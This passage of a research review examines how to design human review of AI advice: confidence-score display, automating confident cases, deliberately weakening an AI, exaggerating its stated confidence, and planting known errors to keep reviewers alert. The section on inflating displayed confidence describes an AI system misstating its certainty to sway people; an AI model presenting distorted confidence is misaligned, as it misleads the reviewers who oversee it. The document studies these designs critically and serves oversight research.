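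The researchers used this curve to predict how well people would do under other policies. In September 2024, they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies. The times in the table are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage | Human time per statement |
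|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, with no AI score | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide everything, with a three-level score | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with no individual scores | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

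The prediction for exact scores is simply the accuracy measured in the first stage.

The three-level policy tests coarsening by sorting scores into low, middle and high groups, split at 40% and 68%, and showing participants the average for each group (24%, 57% or 81%). Participants did about as well with these averages as with exact scores, as the 0.2-point difference is well within the margin of error. This is because the curve V is close to three straight lines joined end to end, and pooling scores along a straight line makes no difference.

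Automating the confident cases had a clearer benefit. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people the exact confidence score on every case, and it cut the time people spent by more than half. It was also more accurate than the AI alone (73.3%), so people's input helped.

Showing participants the AI's scores on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, because scores near the middle contain little information. Without individual scores, participants knew only that 57% of the statements they received were true. Almost all of the AI's benefit therefore came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, much as the earlier calculations for radiologists had suggested.

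### How much effort the scores displaced

Seeing exact scores rather than none reduced participants' effort by about a tenth overall. The drop was much larger where the AI was confident:

| AI's score | Change in time | Change in use of outside sources | Change in accuracy based on the participant's own information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points | +0.2 points |
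| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points | −0.3 points |

Participants cut their effort most on statements the AI rated as probably true, yet what they found out for themselves was barely less accurate. Perhaps the checks they skipped would rarely have changed their minds. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell more on statements rated as probably false because low scores were rare and so had a bigger effect on what people believed.

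The three-level score did not restore participants' effort. They spent almost exactly as much time and consulted outside sources almost exactly as often as with exact scores. This is understandable, since a displayed 81% or 24% still indicates that the AI is fairly sure. To preserve effort, the designer would have to hide more of the AI's confidence, and reviewers would lose that information. With no scores at all, people worked harder but were right 3.4 percentage points less often.

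Hiding the scores might help in a job where effort falls further. Agarwal and colleagues note that the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment reduced their effort by nearly 40% when they had more precise AI advice. A drop of that size could change the curvature of V enough to make a vaguer score the better choice.

### Why one group gained from coarsening and the other didn't

The two experiments differ most in what the reviewers knew. The loan specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so their decisions improved whenever they followed the AI more closely. The fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o couldn't do in this experiment. The fact-checkers' unaided opinions were only weakly correlated with the AI's scores (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so they often had good reason to disagree.

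Agarwal and colleagues checked what would happen if the designer of the fact-checking system cared only about getting people to follow the AI. They replaced V with the chance that a participant gave the same verdict as the AI. The new curve isn't convex, and the best policy for it is a yes-or-no signal split at about 52%, almost exactly the signal that worked for the loan specialists. The two sets of results are compatible because a yes-or-no signal makes people follow the AI more often, which improves decisions when they have nothing to add to its advice.

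But if reviewers have nothing to add, automating the decision is even better than showing them a yes-or-no signal. The case for the signal is thus strongest when a person must make the decision but knows less than the AI. Lenders may well be in this situation, since their AI systems can often use far more data than an underwriter has time to read.

Wording could also explain part of the difference. The loan specialists read a sentence beginning with "Yes" or "No", while the fact-checkers always saw a number. The specialists may have read "Yes" as a recommendation, which people can be reluctant to contradict. But they approved more of the "Yes" applicants when the line was higher, so they weren't simply obeying the word. Neither experiment compared words with numbers for the same categories, so the effect of wording is unknown.

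Tailoring the policy to different kinds of people also looks less promising for fact-checking than for lending. Agarwal and colleagues divided their participants by effort, performance, overconfidence and understanding of the instructions. They predict that separate policies for these groups would raise accuracy by half a point at most.

### When the curve could mislead

The method relies on the assumption that a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the rest of the policy. The assumption can fail when the reviewer and the AI have the same information.

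Suppose a reviewer has exactly the same information as the AI. If the screen shows 50% because that information gives no indication of whether a statement is true, the reviewer can only guess and is right half the time. If the designer has pooled statements the information shows to be true with an equal number it shows to be false, the screen also shows 50%, but the reviewer can tell which are true and is always right. Dreyfuss and Hoong reject the assumption for this reason, since their AI had all the information the loan specialists had.

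The fact-checking experiment shows a mild version of the problem. Participants without an AI score did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. The predictions for the three-level score and both automation policies were within a point of the results. The curve therefore predicted results well for this task, but it would be less reliable for reviewers who read the same file as the AI.

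The method also assumes that people decide how hard to work after they see the score. In Athey and colleagues' model, the hiring manager decides beforehand, based on how good the AI usually is. Effort then depends on the whole policy rather than on any single score. Two systems might both show 57% for a given statement, but a reviewer used to getting confident answers from one of them may have stopped opening the search page.

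Habits like this had little time to form in the experiment, because eight statements under one policy take about six minutes. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement, so they could see when the AI was wrong. A reviewer who works for months without such feedback might check less and less. If the AI handles all the easy cases, the reviewer might instead tire of seeing only hard ones, or get better at them.

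A designer can look for these changes by measuring V again some time after introducing a policy. If reviewers who see a score of 57% are right less often than they were at the start, the original curve and the predictions based on it no longer apply.

### What is left for people to add as the AI improves

Because V describes the reviewers, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer AI's scores without running another experiment. They did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that the best division of work between people and the AI would barely beat the AI alone.

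With the newer model, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements under that policy, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The accuracy they add over full automation would shrink proportionally more, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Most of the statements left to them would have scores close to 33% or 69%, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. It would take about 35 human verdicts to get one more statement right than the AI would alone, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o.

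The newer model is probably better than these figures suggest. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than to the measured 14%.

Organisations that insist on a human verdict for every statement would do worse, relative to the AI alone, as models improve. With GPT-4o, full disclosure scores 0.8 points higher than the AI alone in the sample used for this comparison. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it is predicted to score 3.4 points lower. Coarsening could not make up this loss, because V is roughly convex and so no coarser version of the new model's confidence scores should do noticeably better than the exact ones. To do better, the organisation would have to let the AI decide some of the statements or change how people respond to its confidence scores.

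## Lowering the AI's accuracy or distorting its stated confidence

A designer can also try to influence reviewers by changing the AI itself. Making it less accurate might lead them to check its advice more, and overstating its confidence might lead them to accept good advice they would otherwise ignore.

The main evidence for lowering an AI's accuracy comes from Dell'Acqua's experiment with professional recruiters. Recruiters given the weaker AI spent more time on each application, but their decisions weren't clearly better, and copying the stronger AI's answers would have produced better decisions than theirs. In another experiment, overstating an AI's confidence improved people's decisions, but only by making them follow the AI more closely.

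### A weaker model, random noise or false confidence

The simplest way to lower accuracy is to use a weaker model than the best one available. Its mistakes will mostly be on difficult cases, and its confidence scores may still help reviewers see which answers to doubt.

A designer could instead add random noise to the AI's answers. On yes-or-no questions, reversing one answer in nine at random lowers an AI's accuracy from 95% to 85%. Of the 15 mistakes it now makes per 100 cases, 10 or 11 are correct answers that the designer has reversed. Some of these will be on easy cases, where a reviewer may spot them, but the patients or applicants who get the bad advice are chosen at random.

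False confidence leaves the AI's answers alone and changes only the number shown beside them.

These methods differ in how much they damage the AI's confidence scores, and the quality of those scores can matter more than the AI's accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people answered questions and then saw advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time, but their confidence scores differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final accuracy with these four ranged from 67% to 78% and was higher when the scores were more informative. People given the fifth AI, which was right only 55% of the time, also reached 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the result counts against adding random noise, which reverses some of the AI's answers but leaves them looking as confident as before.

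### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, through an online freelancing platform. They earned their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. From 44 applications for a software job, they chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so the right answers were known.

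The recruiters judged four applications without help and eight with their assigned AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The remaining 32, which came without feedback, counted towards the results. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to one of four conditions:

- No AI.
- An AI that was right about 75% of the time. The instructions said that it had been "performing well" but had made "some mistakes" on close calls.
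- An AI that was right about 85% of the time. It had been "performing very well" and had made "a few mistakes" on close calls.
- A perfect AI, which simply reported the right answer. The instructions said that it was right more than 99% of the time.

The two imperfect AIs were real models from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict the same test scores. The 85% AI was the best model in that study, and the 75% AI combined two average ones. The experiment therefore tested a weaker model rather than one with added noise.

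The table adds each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Result | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Right decisions if the recruiter had copied the AI | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy score that includes confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
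| Time per application | 20.2 seconds | 30.2 seconds | 18.8 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

### Did the weaker AI improve decisions?

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% accurate AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The headline result comes from a second accuracy measure, which also counts how confident the recruiter was in each decision. It runs from 1 for being wrong and extremely confident to 10 for being right and extremely confident. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher on this scale, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

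Turning a wrong decision into a right one adds at most 9 points on this scale, so one extra right decision in 100 can account for at most 0.09 of the 0.21 points. The rest must come from changes in the recruiters' stated confidence. Those changes could be useful if someone later reviews the doubtful cases, but they don't affect who gets an interview.

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that it is more important to compare the recruiters with the AI alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI were about as accurate as the AI itself, while those with the 85% AI were about 11 points less accurate than it. Collins suspected that the AI would also score higher than the recruiters on the confidence scale. A recruiter who copied the 85% AI and always claimed to be extremely confident would have scored 8.65, well above any of the four groups.

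The reported figures imply that, for every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about 18 of its 85 right recommendations and accepted about 7 of its 15 wrong ones. They therefore made more mistakes by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Recruiters with the perfect AI rejected 15% of its recommendations, even though they knew it was almost never wrong.

The published 53% figure for the weaker AI may not be a simple rate of agreement. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time and ignores an AI that is right 75% of the time should still agree with it about 61% of the time by chance. Taken at face value, the figures also mean that recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors, which is hard to believe because they did so much worse alone.

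Popular accounts make the result sound stronger than it is. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI "or no AI at all". In fact, recruiters with the better AI did about 2 points better than those without AI, although the difference wasn't significant. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but adds that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend simply switching to worse models.

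### Did recruiters work harder?

The effect on time is much more convincing. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time per application than those with the 75% AI. This is the drop of nearly 40% mentioned in the previous section.

But recruiters with the better AI spent only 7% less time than recruiters with no AI, and that difference wasn't significant. The weaker AI raised effort by half above the no-AI level. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't predict this increase, because in the model people work hardest when they have no AI.

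Recruiters with the weaker AI may have taken longer because they were weighing doubtful recommendations against their own opinions. The click data support this explanation. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and those with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more parts, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information. If the one-point gain in accuracy is real, each additional correct decision took about 19 more minutes of work.

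Some of the extra effort also faded. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 12.5 seconds longer on each application than those without AI in the first half of the 32 applications, and 7.8 seconds longer in the second half. All this happened within about an hour, so the experiment can't show whether any of the effect would last for months.

Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better, but the accuracy figures don't support this. Between the first and second halves, accuracy rose by 2.7 points with the weaker AI, 3.5 points with the better one and 2.9 points with no AI.

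Experience made more of a difference:

| Recruiters, by their own description | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerable recruiting experience | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| Less recruiting experience | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| Had used AI advice in recruiting | 72.9% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 80.8% |
| Had not | 71.9% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 86.2% |

Experienced recruiters did better with the weaker AI, while less experienced recruiters did slightly better with the stronger one. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI, which suggests that they were more inclined to trust themselves. But only 49 recruiters described themselves as less experienced, or about 12 per condition, so these differences are only weak evidence. An organisation that wanted to degrade its AI would at least need to know which staff would benefit.

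### Was it the accuracy or the description?

Collins argues that the result is hard to interpret because recruiters received different descriptions of the AI as well as different recommendations. For the weaker AI, "very well" became "well", "a few mistakes" became "some mistakes", and 85% became 75%. Any of these changes could have made people more careful. The practice round can't have taught recruiters much about the difference in accuracy, since in eight applications the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the weaker one 2.

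Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect but that the wording might have had some. Research on the effect of stated accuracy is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, on predicting second dates, people followed an AI more when they believed it was more accurate. In the other, on loans, stated accuracy had no significant effect.

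If the description caused the effect, a designer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. The model in *Counting the Bandages* suggests that a worker who believes the AI errs twice as often as it does would let through half as many errors, provided that errors are common enough to be worth checking for. But the extra checking would take more time than it saves in later repairs. The designer would also have to mislead the worker about the error rate, although calling the mistakes "some" instead of "a few" is hardly a lie.

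Collins suggests a direct replication that would mix the descriptions and the AIs, but nobody seems to have published one. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

More recent work supports only one step of the argument, that people rely less on an AI that makes more mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI make ten attempts to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams and win 50 cents per success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the AI had kept failing at the same rates, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so the bids fell less than a third as much as the value did.

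Failures on easy diagrams didn't reduce the bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. This is a discouraging result for using a few silly mistakes to make reviewers more careful. The experiment didn't measure effort or team accuracy.

### The price of a less accurate AI

Suppose a designer adds noise to a 95% AI so that it is right only 85% of the time. A reviewer who accepted everything was right 95% of the time before. To get back to 95%, they must now catch 10 of the AI's 15 errors per 100 cases without rejecting any of its right answers. If they were already catching some errors, they have more to make up:

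| Share of the 95% AI's errors that the reviewer caught | Team accuracy with the 95% AI | Share of the 85% AI's errors that they must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 67% |
| 30% | 96.5% | 77% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 87% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 97% |

These are best cases, because more suspicious reviewers also reject more good advice. If the reviewer in the first row starts rejecting 5% of the AI's right answers, they must catch 95% of its errors to break even. If they reject more than about 6%, they can't break even. Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected more than a fifth of the right answers from the 85%-accurate AI and caught about half of its errors.

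A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) translates this into the reviewer's own accuracy. It applies to yes-or-no questions on which the reviewer and the AI make independent mistakes:

**Team accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − H) × A × T**

H is the reviewer's accuracy without help, and A is the AI's accuracy. T is the chance that a reviewer who is wrong switches to the AI's right answer, and F is the chance that a reviewer who is right switches to the AI's wrong answer.

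If H = 70%, T = 80% and F = 20%, the team is right 92.1% of the time with the 95% AI and 88.3% of the time with the 85% AI. To make up the difference solely by becoming more accurate, the reviewer would have to go from 70% to 83%, which means eliminating more than 40% of their mistakes. The reviewer would need to reach 93% for the team to match the 95% AI working alone.

Rejecting more advice does not by itself make reviewers more accurate. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants in one condition were 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow an AI that was 85% accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time, so their overall accuracy fell.

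*Counting the Bandages* gives a theoretical reason why break-even may be impossible. In its model, each additional minute of checking finds a constant share of the remaining errors. A sensible worker stops when the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute, and that level of risk doesn't depend on how many errors there were at the start. If it is 2%, the final error rate is 2% whether the AI errs 5% or 15% of the time, but checking the worse AI's output takes about twice as long. If the AI errs only 1% of the time, its output isn't worth checking and the final error rate is 1%. In this model, degrading the AI therefore slows the work and never makes the result more accurate. Degrading it can help only if people check in an all-or-nothing way, as in Dell'Acqua's model, or if the worse AI makes them overestimate the risk.

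### How bad is too bad?

An AI can also be so inaccurate that it does more harm than good. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier studies of imperfect automated aids and found that people tended to do worse with an aid that was less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. Dell'Acqua's weaker AI was only 5 percentage points above that threshold. A designer who had to lower accuracy a lot to get a noticeable response might easily go below it.

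The exact limit depends on the task and on how well people do alone. In *Beyond Accuracy*, even an AI that was right only 55% of the time helped a great deal. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested AIs that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick the one telling the truth, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. They answered first and could then switch to the AI's answer. Only some of them knew how accurate the AI was.

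| AI's accuracy | Change in people's accuracy when they didn't know this | Change when they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 points | No change |
| 40% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | +10 points | +10 points |

The two-point changes weren't significant. People who knew that the AI was poor avoided being misled by it, but they did only about as well as they had in their first answers. They gave those answers before hearing about any AI, so the experiment couldn't test whether a poor AI would have made them read more carefully.

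A broader comparison also favours stronger AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), people improved on their unaided results by 0.74 standard deviations when the AI alone outperformed them, and by 0.40 when they outperformed the AI. The tasks differed between the two groups of experiments, so the gap isn't due only to the AI's accuracy.

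### Making the AI sound surer than it is

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) addresses the opposite problem. People often ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are, especially when it reports modest confidence, so the researchers exaggerated its stated confidence.

Participants answered 32 two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move their own. The "AI" position was the average of earlier participants' answers. In the first round of data, people changed their response only about half the time.

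The researchers trained a model on these responses to predict how people would react to any given advice, and used it to find the most helpful distortion of this form:

**Displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × A + β))**

A is the log-odds of the AI's true confidence p in its answer, ln(p / (1 − p)). When α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows p unchanged. Raising β to 1 turns 50% into 73%, 70% into 86% and 90% into 96%. The AI's answer never changes, and answers with higher true confidence are still shown with higher confidence, so the distortion preserves more information than random noise would.

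About 50 new participants did each of four tasks, with the AI's stated confidence either honest or exaggerated. According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), exaggerating it raised participants' accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the AI was right about 90% of the time than on the two where it was right 78% of the time. In a further test with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the paintings task and 1.7 points on the city recognition task. The improvement is statistically significant when the American and British results are combined (p = 0.009).

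Some of the exaggeration may have corrected a real error, because the AI's stated confidence was already off by about 7 points on average. If that confidence was too low, as averages of many people's opinions often are, raising it would also have made it more accurate.

The distortion made people follow better advice more often. It can't have worked by increasing their effort, because they answered before they saw it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who rejected many good recommendations, might have gained more from this than from a weaker AI. But automation would probably have done better still. In the first round, people judging paintings were right 75.5% of the time with honest advice. Adding the British gain of 8.5 points would bring that to about 84%, while the AI alone was right 90% of the time.

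Misstating an AI's confidence harms reviewers who were weighing its advice properly. Suppose an AI is 60% sure of "yes" and the reviewer's independent evidence points to "no" with 70% confidence. Combining the two gives a 61% chance of "no". If the screen shows 80% instead of 60%, the same reasoning gives a 63% chance of "yes". The reviewer switches to "yes" and is right 39% of the time instead of 61%.

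Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead its users and say that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts, or people who use an AI long enough to discover that it exaggerates its confidence. Users who discover this might start discounting all its advice, including warnings that deserve attention.

### What reviewers should know, and what the law requires

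A less accurate AI can make reviewers more careful only if they know it is less accurate. In the game-show experiment, people who didn't know how accurate their AI was switched to its answer about as often when it was 20% accurate (22% of the time) as when it was 60% accurate (25% of the time). An organisation that secretly degraded its AI would therefore get worse advice without more careful reviewers, at least until they noticed the errors. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, but not that a better one existed. Reviewers who knew that their employer was holding back a better AI might resent the extra work.

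False confidence works only if reviewers don't know about it. Anyone who learns that a displayed 86% really means 70% can convert it back.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. This doesn't obviously forbid a weaker model, since "appropriate" needn't mean the best available, but the declaration requirement makes it difficult to degrade a system secretly. Article 14, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "properly understand" its capacities and limitations. Deliberately false confidence scores seem hard to reconcile with that requirement.

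Article 14 also requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output, but it does not specify how to reduce the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the problem. A provider could try to justify a degraded AI as a remedy for automation bias, but would need much better evidence than the recruiter experiment.

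None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those used in hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

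Liability could be a more immediate deterrent. Suppose a hospital has an AI that is 95% accurate but gives its doctors a version that is 85% accurate to keep them alert, and a doctor misses one of the added errors. The doctor may be blamed for a mistake the hospital introduced, and the injured patient's lawyers will ask why the hospital withheld better advice. The hospital's best defence would be that its doctors made fewer mistakes overall with the weaker version, and it would need its own data to show this.

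A hospital that added the errors itself would at least know which answers it had reversed, so it could correct any that the doctor missed before they affected a patient.

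## Planting known errors and paying for checks

To keep reviewers alert, an organisation can mix a few known mistakes into their work instead of making the AI's advice worse, as long as it corrects every mistake it adds. Airports have long done something similar with baggage screeners, who search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear.

Planted errors are a reasonably good way to measure how well reviewers are checking. In laboratory experiments, planting targets also helps people find rare real ones, as long as the two look alike. Nobody seems to have tested whether planted errors make people's decisions more accurate when they have AI advice. Employers could also pay reviewers for catching planted errors, which might work better than paying them for accuracy.

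### Giving the reviewer something to find

A planted error goes through four steps:

1. The system replaces the AI's answer on one case with an answer that the organisation knows to be wrong.
2. The reviewer, who can't tell that this is a test, accepts or rejects it.
3. The system immediately reveals the planted error.
4. The system cancels the planted answer before anyone acts on it. If the case is a live one, the reviewer looks at it again with the AI's real answer.

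Suppose an AI makes one error per 1,000 cases. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day encounters an error about once every two working weeks. If the organisation adds 20 test cases with planted errors to every 1,000 real ones, the reviewer encounters 21 errors in 1,020 cases, or about two a day. The extra cases add 2% to the reviewing time, and the real advice is as accurate as before.

Degrading the AI to the same error rate would give the reviewer just as many errors to find, but unlike planted errors, any they missed could do harm.

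### Why people miss rare errors

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known demonstration, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations, but didn't reliably change their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

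If rarity makes people reluctant to report errors, planting more of them should make people readier to do so. But the organisation may need a lot of them:

| Planted errors added to 1,000 real cases | Errors the reviewer meets | Share of cases with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 21 | 2.1% |
| 110 | 111 | 10% |
| 998 | 999 | 50% |

Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of images, still rare enough to make people reluctant. Adding 20 planted errors would therefore leave the reviewer in the range where the problem is well documented. Few experiments have gone below 1%, so it's hard to say how much better 2% is than 0.1%.

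The rare-target effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Feedback on planted errors should have the opposite effect, because it reminds people that errors exist. Complete feedback is rarely possible. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, points out that an organisation that always knew the right answer wouldn't need the screener.

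### Imaginary weapons in real luggage

Airports call their version "threat image projection". The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees a suspicious item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

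The system also records the screener's hit rate, the share of projected items they detect. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rate. Screeners therefore have a reason to look carefully even if no real bomb ever comes through.

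This works best if the projections look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated images from a sample of 600 from a European airport. They saw visual flaws in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They considered the scene implausible in 26%, for instance because a gun was lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems.

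Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because the other two thirds looked realistic. But they warn that screeners could start looking for flaws in the projection instead of looking for weapons. Someone reviewing AI-written reports could likewise learn to recognize planted errors by their style, without checking the facts.

### What a hit rate measures

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. It first measured reliability, the share of variation in screeners' hit rates that reflects real differences between them rather than luck.

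In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal for decisions about individuals, required 357. By the last half-year, these numbers had risen to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728 images. Hit rates had risen towards 90%, so screeners differed less. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored pictures.

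Suppose an organisation disciplines or retrains reviewers who catch fewer than 80% of planted errors, and one reviewer's true rate is 85%. With 20 planted errors, that reviewer has a 17% chance of falling below 80% through bad luck. With 100, the chance is about 7%, but at 20 planted errors per 1,000 cases, the reviewer would have to get through 5,000 cases to see that many.

Buser and colleagues then tested whether the hit rate predicts how well screeners detect real weapons. In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to get prohibited items past the screeners, who found 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to finding about 85% of the items instead of 79%.

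Screeners had higher hit rates on projections than on the covert tests, so a screener who detects 90% of projected weapons will probably detect fewer than 90% of real ones. Projection hit rates are more reliable for ranking screeners than for estimating what share of real weapons each will detect.

These results show that projections can measure how well people search, but not whether projections make people search better, because Buser and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without them.

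A hit rate also leaves out false alarms. As Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains, two equally able screeners can have different hit rates because one is readier to report a threat. Signal detection theory separates ability from readiness with the measure d′:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the AI's right answers, while another catches 90% and wrongly rejects 20%. The first has a d′ of 2.5 and the second 2.1, so the second reviewer is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones despite catching more errors.

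Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend scoring reviewers on clean cases as well as planted errors, since someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They also point out that planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the types of error planted. For example, a reviewer who catches every wrong date may still overlook a missing clause.

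Even a fairly large test gives only a rough estimate of how well a reviewer detects errors. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a reviewer detects half of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Testing this reviewer on 100 errors and 100 clean cases gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25, which is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 31% to 69% at the same false-alarm rate. Using 400 clean cases narrows the range to about 38% to 62%.

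### Do planted errors help people find real ones?

The best controlled evidence comes from a much simpler task than checking luggage. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the ordinary version, 10% of 250 images contained a T and the students got no feedback. In another version, the researchers mixed in 50 more images that all contained a T, and circled the T in each one after the student answered.

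Fifty of the 102 students searched both with and without planted targets, and they found significantly more of the real targets when planted ones were added. The others got their extra images, half of which contained a T, in a single block halfway through and improved by a similar amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got much better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. When a letter made up only 20% of the planted targets, they still got slightly better at finding it.

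Eye tracking of 32 more students suggests why. When most of the planted targets were one letter, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. They looked first at shapes that resembled that letter, but didn't examine more of the picture. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

The students did not become more thorough in general, so an organisation would have to know what kinds of mistake its AI makes and plant all of them. Planting errors would not help reviewers catch unfamiliar ones, which are often those the organisation most needs a human to catch. The experiments also used far more planted targets than airports do. In the first experiment, one image in six had a planted target, which raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%.

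Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. The bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

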